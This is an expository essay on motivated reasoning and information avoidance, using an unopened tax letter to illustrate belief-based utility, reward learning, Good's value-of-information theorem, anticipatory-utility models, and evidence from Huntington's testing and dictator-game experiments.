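# Motivated reasoning and information avoidance as attention shaped by reward

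## Beliefs that please or hurt, and thinking as a kind of action

Motivated reasoning is thinking that leans towards a conclusion because the thinker wants it rather than because the evidence supports it. Information avoidance is choosing not to get or look at information one knows is available, even when it is free and useful. Psychologists have done most of the work on motivated reasoning and economists much of the work on avoidance, and both have had to explain why people would deprive themselves of facts they could use. One explanation treats attending to something, checking it and letting it go as actions. If people learn these actions from their consequences, as they learn movements, then thoughts that regularly end badly should become rarer. The same reasoning may apply to AI systems trained with rewards.

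### An unopened letter

A freelance translator leaves a letter from the tax office unopened on her hall table. She had a good year, put too little money aside and suspects that the letter is a demand for payment. Opening it would take ten seconds. If she does owe money, she would be better off finding out now, while she can still arrange to pay in instalments, than in the spring, after a surcharge.

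So far she has failed to obtain a fact. Suppose instead that she opens the letter, reads that she owes 2,400 pounds, puts it in a drawer and avoids thinking about it. She now has the fact but doesn't attend to it. Or she might keep the letter in front of her and argue that tax offices make mistakes, that a friend once received a demand in error, and that the large invoice surely belonged to the year before. If she gives these points more weight than she would in a stranger's case, she is weighing the evidence unfairly. Or she might accept everything in the letter but tell her husband that there was nothing in the post, in which case she has judged the evidence properly and is hiding what she knows from him.

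The husband cannot tell these cases apart, because in all of them he hears nothing about a tax debt, but they need different remedies. Reading the letter aloud to her would deal with the sealed envelope and, for a minute or two, with the drawer. It would do little about the arguing and nothing about the silence at dinner.

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the research, calls avoidance "active" when two conditions hold. The person must know the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. The translator meets both conditions. A woman who never noticed the envelope under a takeaway menu fails the first. If she is running for a train and would gladly read the letter if it took no time, she is just busy. In practice, busy people and avoidant people are hard to tell apart,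 because nearly all information takes a little effort to get or read, and people can use that effort as an excuse, to themselves as well as to others.

Information avoidance includes preferring not to look again at something unpleasant, even when a person knows quite exactly what a second look would show. Golman and colleagues also count forgetting as a tactic, since someone who never goes back over an unpleasant fact may eventually forget it.

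Their use of "information avoidance" also covers the arguing. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, instead concentrated on how people reason and left out most studies of which information they like to observe. It is clearer to keep "information avoidance" for the envelope and drawer cases and "motivated reasoning" for the arguing, though neither term covers the dinner table case.

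Kunda also distinguished two motives that can drive reasoning: an accuracy goal, which is wanting the right answer whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is wanting a particular answer. Only directional goals produce motivated reasoning in the sense used here. Kunda argues that people with such goals reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The translator cannot simply decide that she owes nothing. She needs the friend's story and the misdated invoice to support that conclusion, and she finds them through a search of memory already biased by her wish.

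### How a belief can cost something

Leaving a bill unopened does not change the debt, so it is not obvious what a person gains by doing it. According to the view that became dominant in economics around the middle of the twentieth century, they gain nothing. Molnar and Loewenstein (2022) describe this view in *Thoughts and Players*. On this view, beliefs are the probabilities a person gives to outcomes, and they matter only as inputs to decisions. Information is worth only as much as it improves those decisions. Someone who fits this description never turns down free information.

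Their alternative is belief-based utility, the pleasure or pain that comes from holding a belief, true or false, apart from what happens in the world. The idea is older than the view it challenges: Jeremy Bentham's list of pleasures and pains included those of memory, imagination and expectation. The game theorist Thomas Schelling later wrote that "we also consume by thinking". The translator's belief that she owes money she does not have hurts her as soon as she forms it, months before anything leaves her account. That pain can sometimes outweigh the surcharge.

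*Why and When Beliefs Change*, published in Perspectives on Psychological Science, argues that holding a belief has emotional and material outcomes, only some of which depend on whether the belief is accurate. The translator would feel the same dread if the tax office had made a mistake, but the surcharge depends on what she really owes.

This raises what Molnar and Loewenstein call a fundamental problem. If beliefs brought pleasure directly and people could choose them, hardly anyone would believe they owed money, since believing that a debt doesn't exist is in principle trivially easy compared with paying it off. Something must keep beliefs close to the facts, and an account of motivated reasoning has to explain both that constraint and how people get around it.

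Valence is how good or bad a thought, belief or outcome seems to the person who has it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in the introduction to his *Valence* series, a set of essays on the brain as a learning system, uses the word more narrowly, for a signal attached to the current thought. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and may turn into action; if it is negative, another thought replaces it. Byrnes conjectures that the brain has one such signal. In this sense, the envelope has no fixed valence, because "find out how much I owe" may repel her while "clear the table before my mother comes" attracts her. Valence also differs from pleasure. She may dislike every second of opening the letter and do it anyway, because the thought of being done with it appeals to her.

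### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning how to act from the rewards that follow one's actions. The learner, or agent, may be a person, an animal or a program. Its state is everything about the situation that bears on the choice, such as the letter on the table, a free evening and a middling mood. The agent takes an action, such as opening the letter or walking past. It then receives a reward, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones, and enters a new state. Its policy is its rule for acting, usually a set of probabilities for each action in each state. The value of a state or an action is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. An action can therefore bring a bad reward now and still have a higher value than the alternatives. Opening the letter is unpleasant tonight, but it may have a higher value than walking past if it avoids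 a surcharge.

An agent has to estimate values from experience. A common method corrects each estimate by the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If Q(s, a) stands for the estimated value of action a in state s, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

where δ is the reward prediction error and α, the learning rate, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Say the translator starts out neutral about official letters, with an estimate of 0, and the first one ruins her evening, which counts as −10 on some scale. With a learning rate of 0.2 her estimate for opening such letters falls to −2. A second letter, just as bad, is now 8 worse than expected, and the estimate falls to −3.6. As bad letters become what she expects, each one teaches her less.

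She saw the envelope, thought about tax, picked the envelope up, tore it open and read the letter, and her evening was ruined. Credit assignment is working out which of these earlier actions a later reward should strengthen or weaken. Many algorithms do this by passing value estimates back one step at a time. Reading the letter was bad, so tearing open the envelope, which reliably leads to reading, becomes bad too, and then so does picking it up. After enough letters, the estimated value drops when she first thinks of the tax office. The surcharge is much harder to assign because it arrives months later, after thousands of other actions. To learn from it, she would have to connect a penalty in March with walking past a table in October.

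Actions in this scheme can be mental. A cognitive action is a step inside the mind or model that an agent can choose and learn, such as attending to the envelope, recalling last year's bill, checking a sum or dropping the subject. Suppose "thinking about the letter" has a learned value of −3 and "thinking about dinner" a value of 0. Switching from the letter to dinner earns her nothing and changes nothing outside her head. But for a step in the middle of a sequence, the prediction error also includes the change in expected future reward, which here is +3. By the rule above, she becomes a little more likely to drop the letter next time. The +3 is a mistake, because she still owes the surcharge while thinking about dinner. A learner with perfect credit assignment would have given "thinking about dinner" a lower value too.

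Some evidence suggests that people learn which mental steps to take from the results. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, treat planning as a series of choices among mental operations. In their model, the state is the set of probabilities the planner assigns to possible states of the world. The actions are computations, plus the option to stop and act on what she has. The reward balances the cost of computing against the return she expects from acting. In the experiment they modelled, participants clicked to gather information, which showed what they were considering, and every problem called for the same unfamiliar strategy. The share of participants' strategies that fitted the problem rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% after 120 trials. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023),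 also by He and Lieder, analyses data in which people adjusted how much they planned to the costs and benefits of planning, which suggests they can also learn when to stop.

These results support only part of the argument. The fitted models discovered the strategy more slowly than the participants did, which suggests that people use something besides this kind of learning. More importantly, the tasks gave participants nothing to dread. He and Lieder come closest with a set of model variants in which the effort of thinking feels better or worse to different people, and these variants were the best fit for about 35% of participants. Explaining the hall table example requires adding another term to the reward, for the pain of what the thinking may reveal.

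### One envelope, two kinds of learning

Suppose the translator opens the letter after all. She expected to owe 500 pounds and reads that she owes 2,400. Learning from prediction corrects beliefs towards what the learner observes, so her belief about the debt moves towards 2,400, as readily as it would have moved towards a refund. But learning from reward strengthens whatever was rewarded, and opening the letter made her evening worse than she expected. She now values opening letters less, so she is less likely to read the next one, even though she is better informed about this one.

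Byrnes uses this division in *Valence & Beliefs*, a later essay in the series, to explain why wishful thinking has limits. He says the brain's model of the world learns by predicting sensory input, so wanting a refund cannot make a person read the 2,400 on the page as one. But the model can learn only from the data it gets, and reward influences where a person looks, what she reads and what she dwells on. Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument with a similar example, a person who dreads opening a budgeting program because he is probably behind on his taxes. Alexander argues that if reward could train every part of such thinking, people could train themselves to believe their taxes were done, and no official letter would ever convince them otherwise. If it could train only a small part (he suggests 5%), they would still learn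 not to check.

The hypothesis, then, is that reward determines which evidence people attend to and learn their beliefs from, but does not change those beliefs directly. This would solve the puzzle about belief-based utility. Prediction keeps beliefs near the facts people take in, and people influence their beliefs by controlling which facts those are.

Selection alone does not produce a comfortable belief. A woman who leaves the letter unopened has learned nothing, so she should still suspect that it is a demand. If anything, she should suspect it more, because she knows that she opens the letters that look like refunds. To end up thinking that all is well, she must also fail to allow for her own avoidance. Kunda holds that people do fail in this way, not realising that they have drawn on only part of what they know. Byrnes attributes the failure to attention, since people can also avoid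 thinking about how selective they are being.

Alexander thinks reward might shape more than this, including how much someone updates on a contrary fact. If he is right, the translator could read every line with full attention and still believe too little of it. Byrnes's own view allows for another kind of error, because he thinks people categorize things partly by how they feel about them. Someone might class an unwelcome sum as a clerical error when it is really a debt.

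If the strict version is true, wishes should strongly affect what people open, recall and stay with, but have little effect once everyone has attended equally to the same evidence. Avoidance should also show signs of being learned. Suppose the tax office began to send mostly refunds. A person who avoids its letters because she has reasoned that the news will hurt should start opening them as soon as she hears of the change. A person who has learned to avoid them should keep doing so for a while, open a few under pressure, and gradually stop avoiding them. Avoidance should also be rare where ignorance brings a quick and personal penalty, because credit assignment is easy there.

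If beliefs followed wishes even when evidence and attention were held fixed, that would count against the hypothesis. But they are hard to hold fixed. An experimenter can show the translator the letter and track her eyes, but cannot easily see which memories she recalls as she reads. A defender of the hypothesis could then attribute any remaining bias to those memories. Without some independent measure of attention and recall, the strict version of the hypothesis would fit every result.

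As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs, without any influence from wishes, could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning. For example, a woman who has paid on time for twenty years finds a demand for payment implausible, and she is right to give some weight to the possibility of a clerical error. A fair test therefore has to compare people who have the same expectations but want different things.

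At three in the morning, the translator cannot stop thinking about the envelope. If painful thoughts die out, this one should have been among the first to go. Byrnes concedes that anxious rumination is a counterexample and attributes it to involuntary attention, which the main reward-learning system in his model does not control. An itch holds the mind in the same way. He may well be right, but then reward controls only part of attention, and the hypothesis needs a way to predict whether she will forget a given letter or lie awake thinking about it.

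## When ignorance is worth more than information

### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose the translator cares only about money and thinks there is a 30% chance that the letter is a demand. She could take out a loan today to cover the bill. If she owes money, borrowing now leaves her 50 pounds better off than paying late. If she owes nothing, she loses 100 pounds in fees. (All figures for the translator, here and below, are illustrative.) Borrowing without reading the letter is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 100 = −55 pounds on average, so if she leaves it shut she does nothing and gets 0. If she reads it first, she borrows if she owes money and does nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 pounds on average.

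The instrumental value of information is how much it improves later decisions, and here it is 15 pounds. The figure depends on what she would have done without the letter. If a mistaken loan cost her only 10 pounds, she would borrow anyway and expect to gain 8 pounds, so the letter would add 7. The letter's value would fall to zero if a mistake cost nothing, but it would not be negative whatever the costs were.

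The statistician I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. Let a stand for the acts open to a person and e for the possible results of looking. P(e) is the probability she gives to each result, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a once she has learned e. If she chooses without looking, she has to settle on one act for all cases, and the most she can expect is

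max_a Σ_e P(e) · EU(a | e).

If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each result, and expects

Σ_e P(e) · max_a EU(a | e).

Call the best single act a*. Whatever she learns, she can still choose a*, so the best act given e is at least as good as a*. Every term in the second sum, and therefore the total, is at least as large as it would be under a*. The two totals are equal only if a* is best whatever she finds. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state separately. It cannot raise less income that way than with one regime for the whole country, because it could choose that same regime for every state.

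Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved this before Good in a two-page note published posthumously, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that if one source of information is a blurred version of another, nobody who cares only about outcomes can expect to do better with the blurred one.

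Good also applied his theorem to evidence that people already have but ignore. Torsell explains that Good treated what a person knows as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation. If the person gives up nothing by consulting it, the proof applies again.

The theorem guarantees a gain only in expectation. A misprint in a letter can lead its reader to a worse decision than she would have made without it. Ahmed and Salow also set out several assumptions that the proof needs. Looking must have no drawbacks of its own, such as lost time or missed opportunities. It must not affect the events that determine how well each act turns out. And the person must expect to update her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

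Philosophers have found cases where one of these assumptions, or a less obvious one, fails. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. She may bet 60 cents to win a dollar if the hand is on an even number, or make the same bet on odd. Without looking, she refuses both. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand was. Some philosophers dispute the example's assumption that she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the theorem also fails for some people who cannot put a single number on their beliefs.

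None of this gives the translator much of an excuse, since the letter states the sum in plain figures. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case closer to hers. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out who the villain is, but she would rather not, because knowing would spoil the novel. The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the value of an act depends on how the world is, whether or not the person knows it. That assumption is false for a reader who enjoys suspense, and also for the translator if a belief can be painful in itself.

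### How suspicion feels

Let p be the probability that the translator assigns to bad news, and let u(p) be how she feels while she holds that belief, measured in pounds. The function u(p) is her belief-based utility. In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, Caplin and Leahy (2001) extended the standard theory of choice in this way to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know it.

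Before she opens the letter, p is 0.3. Afterwards it is 1 if she owes money and 0 if she doesn't. She gives those results chances of 30% and 70%, so the average of her later beliefs is still 0.3. This holds for any honest source of information: a person who updates correctly cannot expect, on average, to become more worried or less. Looking spreads her beliefs out around the same average. Its expected effect on her feelings is therefore

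p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(0) − u(p),

and the sign depends on the shape of u. If u is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, the average of the two ends lies below the curve, and looking makes her feel worse on average. If u is a straight line, looking makes no difference to her feelings. If u is convex, bending upwards, looking makes her feel better. The three rows below use curves that agree completely about certainty. Knowing she owes nothing feels like 0 and knowing she owes feels like −80. They differ only in how it feels to suspect.

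| Feeling at belief p | Letter shut | Opened, on average | Change in feeling | Change plus the 15 saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −80p² (concave) | −7.2 | −24 | −16.8 | −1.8 | stays shut |
| −80p (straight line) | −24 | −24 | 0 | +15 | opened |
| −80√p (convex) | −43.8 | −24 | +19.8 | +34.8 | opened |

A translator with the concave curve can live with a 30% suspicion because most of the pain comes when she is close to certain. She gives up 15 pounds to avoid finding out, and by her own standards she is right to do so. With the convex curve, a 30% suspicion already causes more than half the pain of certainty. She would open the letter even if she could do nothing about the debt, and would pay up to 19.8 pounds to open it.

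Avoidance therefore depends on how much of the pain suspicion has already caused, not just on dread of bad news. All three women dread a demand equally, yet two of them open the letter. People may also misjudge this about themselves. Golman and colleagues point out that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. Someone whose feelings follow the convex curve, but who imagines that they follow the concave one, will avoid a letter that would have brought her relief.

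The concave curve also predicts that she will open the letter if she thinks bad news is likely enough. On average, opening it worsens her feelings by 80p(1 − p) and saves her 50p, so she leaves it shut while p is below 0.375 and opens it above that. (Above two thirds she would borrow even without reading it, which reduces the saving but doesn't change the result.) Someone who is nearly sure of bad news has already felt most of the pain. Yet people sometimes do the reverse, as when women whose symptoms of breast cancer are getting worse delay seeing a doctor for longer.

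### Patients who stay away

The most detailed use of the curvature condition concerns medicine. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, describes a patient who can learn her diagnosis s at no cost and then choose a treatment t. Her later health will be s − l(s, t), where l is the harm done by a treatment that doesn't fit the diagnosis. What she feels now is u of the health she expects, given what she knows. If t* is the best treatment she can choose without a diagnosis, she stays away from the doctor when

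u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)]).

The left side is how much worse knowing makes her feel, and the right side is the value to her of looking forward to better treatment. The left side is positive when u is concave, but it may still be smaller than the right.

For some medical conditions the left side disappears. If every possible diagnosis is fully curable, as with most causes of diarrhoea, no diagnosis is bad news once the patient has the right treatment, so she always wants to know. If choosing a treatment blindly would leave her worse off, on average, than the worst diagnosis properly treated, she also wants to know. Anxiety of this kind gives her a reason to avoid finding things out, but not to skip precautions that need no information, such as wearing sunscreen or washing her hands.

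In Kőszegi's model, a patient almost never avoids minor news but may avoid grave news, whereas ordinary cost-benefit reasoning implies that she should be more willing to see a doctor about something serious. Suppose the translator knows she owes about 500 pounds, but the exact sum could be higher or lower by x, with equal chances. Knowing it would save her 10 pence for each pound of error in what she sets aside, or 0.1x. If her feeling about an expected debt of m pounds is −0.001m², finding out lowers her expected feeling by 0.001x². If x is 50, she gains 5 and loses 2.5, so she looks. If x is 200, she gains 20 and loses 40, so she doesn't. The benefit grows in proportion to x, while the emotional loss grows with x². More generally, any smooth u is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and a person with a straight-line u is neutral about information.

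Kőszegi also asks whether such a patient might prefer a bad doctor, who would tell her less. Under particular assumptions about her feelings and the spread of possible diagnoses, she goes to the best doctor available or to none. If she can bear what a mediocre doctor would tell her, a slightly more accurate doctor adds only a small piece of news, and she accepts small pieces of news.

Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, ask what test would suit such a patient best, and their answer is rather different. In their test, a good result proves that she will stay healthy, while a bad result means her risk is higher than she thought but leaves room for hope. The test therefore gives some false positives but no false negatives. The two answers are compatible, because Kőszegi's doctors differ only in how much noise they add to every diagnosis, whereas Schweizer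 and Szech can make the bad result vague while keeping the good one precise.

Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler raised a more serious objection, which Golman and colleagues report. In models like these, whether a person dislikes information does not depend on what she already believes. Suppose that when her suspicion is 30%, the translator prefers the vaguer of any two reports about her tax. Since reports can move her belief anywhere between 0 and 1, her u must be concave over that whole range. She should therefore also prefer the vaguer report when her suspicion is 5% or 90%. But people seem happy to look when they expect good news and reluctant when they expect bad.

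Attention can account for this pattern through attention utility, the pleasure or pain of attending to a fact, even one already known. Golman and colleagues describe a model by Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, designed for investors, in which news affects people more when they attend to it. Suppose a demand feels like −80 to the translator and a clean account like +20, and each counts half as much while the letter is shut. If the chance of a demand is p, her average feeling is 20 − 100p once she looks and half that while the letter stays shut. Looking raises her average feeling from 5 to 10 if p is 0.1, but lowers it from −15 to −30 if p is 0.5. When she can do nothing useful with the news, she looks if the chance of a demand is below 20% and looks away if it is above. This explanation does not need a curve. It also covers the drawer, where a second look still hurts even though it tells her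 nothing.

### Choosing the belief itself

In all of these models, people update their beliefs honestly and choose only whether to look. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) goes further and asks which beliefs would make a person's life go best if she could choose them. The person in the model enjoys the future in advance, so optimism makes her happier now, but it also makes her decisions worse because she acts on her beliefs. Optimal expectations are the believed probabilities that give her the highest average well-being over her lifetime, with outcomes weighted by their true probabilities.

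With two periods, where the agent waits in the first and consumes in the second, well-being is

W = ½ · Ê[U] + ½ · E[U].

Ê is the expectation under the beliefs she holds and E the expectation under the true probabilities. The first term is anticipation and the second is what she actually gets. Both depend on her choices, and those follow from her beliefs. (Brunnermeier and Parker also discount the future, which does not affect the argument.)

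Brunnermeier and Parker find that the best beliefs are typically a little too optimistic. Say the true chance of a debt is 0.3 and the translator believes it is 0.3 − b. Suppose her feeling equals −80 times the chance she believes in, so the bias b improves it by 80b. The bias also leads her to set too little money aside. Small departures from the best decision do very little harm, so let the loss from this mistake be 400b². A bias of 0.01 then brings her 0.8 in comfort and a loss of 0.04. A bias of 0.1 brings 8 in comfort and a loss of 4, which is the best she can do, and at 0.2 the two cancel out. The gain is first-order, meaning that it grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss is second-order, meaning that it grows with the bias squared, so a small step from accurate beliefs towards optimism leaves her better off.

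In their model of investment, the optimists either put more money into a risky asset than an investor with accurate beliefs would, or bet against it when that investor would buy. If an asset resembles a lottery ticket, with a small chance of a huge payoff, they may buy it even though it loses money on average, because they can then dream about winning. They have to buy it to have that dream, since people can overrate their ticket's chance of winning but can't believe they will win without a ticket.

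It seems natural that such a person would avoid tests, and Golman and colleagues count this kind of optimism among the motives for information avoidance. At the best bias, the translator believes the chance of a debt is 0.2, and her feeling is −16. If she opens the letter, she learns the truth, and her feeling averages −24. Even with a straight-line u, then, looking makes her feel worse by 8 on average. Unless the news is useful enough to make up for that, she is better off leaving the letter shut.

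But the translator doesn't know this. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people are unaware that their beliefs are biased, and they reason from those beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. She expects her mood after opening the letter to average 0.2 × −80 = −16, the same as it is now. She also expects opening it to save her an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 pounds, so she opens it. Good's theorem still applies when her probabilities are wrong, so by her own calculation she should look. She would see no use in the letter only if she thought a debt impossible, and even then she would be indifferent to it rather than afraid.

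Optimism alone doesn't explain avoidance. Her feelings might be concave after all, or the process that keeps her beliefs optimistic might also steer her away from letters, guided by the true odds, which she doesn't know. The second idea fits with learning from reward, since a habit of leaving letters shut can reflect how past letters turned out even if she has never worked out the odds.

Brunnermeier and Parker's model also differs from the hypothesis that prediction keeps beliefs close to the evidence. In the basic version of their model, only the harm from bad decisions limits optimism. If nothing the translator could do would affect the debt, her best belief is that there is no debt, however suspicious the envelope looks. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that real beliefs may be harder to distort, and suggest adding a penalty for moving far from reality. Without that penalty, people should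 be most deluded when nothing depends on what they believe. If evidence limits optimism, they should stay fairly realistic even then, as long as they have looked at it.

### Rewarding a belief

The choice about the letter can also be written as a problem in reinforcement learning. The translator's state includes whether she owes money, which she cannot see. When part of the state is hidden, an agent can act on its belief state, the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world. Opening the letter is then an action that leads to a new belief state. With b for the belief state, o for what the agent observes next and b′ for the belief after observing it, the value of a belief state is

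V(b) = max_a [ r(b, a) + u(b) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ].

Here r(b, a) is the ordinary reward expected from action a, u(b) is the reward for holding the belief, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Without u(b), Good's theorem holds again. The expected reward of any fixed plan of action is a straight line in the probabilities. The agent picks the best plan at each belief, so V is the upper edge of many straight lines, and that edge can only bend upwards. For the translator's loan, the lines are 0 for doing nothing and 50p − 100(1 − p) for borrowing, and the edge bends upwards where they cross, at p = 2/3. Because V is convex, free information never lowers its expected value. If u is added and is concave enough to outweigh the upward bend, the agent will turn away observations that would have improved its decisions. If u is convex, the agent will seek more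 information than its decisions require. Robot designers have used one such u, a reward for certainty, to make their machines explore.

An agent like this fits the strict version of the hypothesis about reward and evidence, because it is biased only in which observations it seeks. If it could also take actions that changed b without any observation, it could get the reward for a pleasant belief just by adopting that belief. Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists are closer to this second kind of agent, and the only downside of their optimism is that it leads to bad decisions.

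A learner can come to avoid letters without knowing the shape of u. With the concave curve, the translator's feeling falls from −7.2 to −80, a drop of 72.8, when a letter turns out to be a demand, and rises by 7.2 when it turns out to be harmless. If 30% of letters are demands, opening one changes her feeling by −16.8 on average, and her estimate of the value of opening will settle near that figure if she learns from feeling alone. The 15 pounds saved should raise the estimate to −1.8. But the saving is a surcharge avoided months later, so a learner that assigns credit badly may fail to link most of it to opening the letter. Such a learner would leave letters shut even if u were only slightly concave and opening them were well worth it.

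### Pain tonight, savings in the spring

The translator might also leave the letter shut out of impatience alone. Suppose u is a straight line, so the news leaves her average feeling unchanged, but she would pay 6 pounds to avoid the unpleasantness of dealing with any letter from the tax office tonight. The expected saving of 15 pounds comes in the spring. If she values everything later than today at a third of its full value, the saving is worth 5 pounds to her now, so she leaves the letter shut. Strictly speaking, this is no exception to Good's theorem, which assumes that looking is free.

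If someone asks her the same evening about opening it next Saturday, she sincerely plans to do it, because the unpleasantness and the saving are now both in the future and count for 2 and 5. On Saturday the unpleasantness counts for 6 again. She may keep planning to open the letter and putting it off until the surcharge arrives. Economists call this present bias. It differs from bad credit assignment because she knows about the surcharge and could explain it.

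An observer could tell impatience from concave feelings by offering her, today, a binding arrangement for her husband to open the letter next Saturday and read it out. If she is impatient, she should accept, since it commits her to what she already plans to do. If her feelings are concave and she is patient, she should refuse, because knowing will take away as much of her calm next week as it would tonight. Paying out the saving as soon as she opens the letter would also help the impatient woman, for whom 15 pounds tonight easily outweighs 6, but with the concave curve she would still be 1.8 short.

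The two causes can also occur together. Caplin and Leahy show that feelings of anticipation can make people's preferences inconsistent over time. In the autumn, the translator values a calm winter, so leaving the letter shut is the right choice by her standards at the time. By spring the calm is over and she still owes the surcharge, so she may well wish she had opened the letter.

People who know they are impatient may have a reason to stay ignorant. Golman and colleagues cite work by Carrillo and Mariotti, in which a person avoids information so that her later self won't reconsider a decision and give in to temptation. Suppose the translator has been saving 200 pounds a month because she fears a tax demand, and she wants to keep saving whatever the tax office says. If she read that she was due a refund, she would probably stop saving and spend the money, so she leaves the letter shut. To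 her husband this would look like dread, although the news she is avoiding is good.

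## Evidence that people avoid finding out and avoid looking

The translator's husband sees only an unopened letter, which could mean dread, impatience, a plan to keep saving or a busy week. Researchers who study real decisions have much the same problem. They can count what people leave unread, but to learn why, they have to find situations that rule out some of these reasons.

### A test that few people take

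Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that causes involuntary movements, mental decline and psychiatric illness. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about 20 years later, and there is no cure. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who has it eventually falls ill. Since 1993, people have been able to find out from a blood test whether they have it.

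Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used the records of 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease who had joined a study at about 40 clinics in the United States and Canada. None had taken the genetic test when they joined. Roughly every nine months, they answered questions about their lives and estimated how likely they were to carry the mutation, and an examiner checked them for signs of the disease. Over ten years, about 7% took the test, and only about 5% took it before they had any symptoms.

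The test result would have been useful for planning. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, and they reported more major changes in their finances. Untested people behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were not carriers. Many untested people must have been carriers, so some were probably making plans they would have changed if they had known.

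The laboratory charges 200 to 300 dollars for the test, and the visits to a neurologist and a genetic counsellor that most centres require may double the bill. That expense alone seems unlikely to have kept nine in ten people away for a decade. Some may also have wanted to keep the result from insurers. Many of those who took the test paid for it themselves although their insurance would have covered it, probably to keep the result private, and someone who never takes the test has nothing to tell an insurer. Avoiding the test for this reason would be strategic ignorance, which means staying ignorant because knowing would put one in a weaker position. A person can do this without dreading the result.

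The study also admitted only people who had not yet taken the test, so it left out those most eager to take it. Oster and colleagues reply that only 5 to 10% of people at risk take a predictive test in their lifetimes, so the study cannot have missed many such people.

Participants who did take the test tended to do so when things looked worse. The more signs the examiner had found at one visit, the more likely a participant was to take the test before the next. Examiners did not share their findings, so participants must have been responding to changes they noticed themselves. In a separate group of untested patients who had noticed symptoms, 75% went on to take the test. The concave curve predicts this pattern, whereas a person who looks only when she expects good news would do the opposite. People whose odds had improved because they had reached later middle age in good health were no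 more likely than anyone else to take the test.

Far more people want to know their risk of other diseases. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, as did about 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer. For Alzheimer's disease, only 25% of the people researchers contacted were interested. Interest seems to be higher where patients can act on the result, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ in how much they reveal.

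Oster and colleagues also reported that untested people with more advanced symptoms were too optimistic about their risk. Among those in whom the examiner saw definite signs of the disease, people put their chance of carrying the mutation at 52% on average, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it. The researchers explained both the optimism and the avoidance by optimal expectations, since a person who takes the test can no longer choose a comforting belief. They first reported that people with few symptoms were too optimistic as well, but in 2016 they corrected a miscalculation of the actual risks and found that this group judged its risk correctly.

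A rival explanation for this last group is that Huntington disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own disabilities, as Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Patients underestimate their own difficulties but rate other people's accurately. In one study, the participants had already tested positive for the mutation, so they were not protecting a hope of being healthy. Even so, half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first.

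The correction makes this objection more serious, because the remaining optimists are the people whose brains the disease is most likely to have damaged. But brain damage cannot explain why so few people without symptoms took the test, because about half of them had not inherited the mutation. They also judged their odds correctly on average, and those who chose not to take the test knew what it might tell them.

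### A button that costs nothing to press

People also avoid facts about how their choices affect others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* with a dictator game, in which one participant alone decides how much money she and a stranger get. She can take 6 dollars and leave the stranger 1, or give them each 5 (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). When participants can see what both people will get, most choose the equal split.

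Dana and colleagues then hid the stranger's payments. The participant still knows that one option pays her 6 dollars and the other 5, but not which is better for the stranger. She can find out for free by clicking a button. In experiments of this kind, about half of the participants do not click, and selfish choices become more common than when everyone sees the payments.

Suppose the two arrangements are equally likely, and the guilt of knowingly taking the 6 dollars at the stranger's expense would feel as bad to her as losing 1.50. If she clicks, she will take 6 dollars when that does no harm and 5 when it would, an average of 5.50. If she takes the 6 dollars without clicking, there is a 50% chance that she has done harm. She is better off not clicking if that possibility feels less bad than losing 50 cents. If half the risk brought half the guilt, it would feel like losing 75 cents, and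 she would click. So she avoids the information only if a 50% chance of harm feels less than a third as bad as known harm. This is the same concave curve as before, with guilt in place of dread.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

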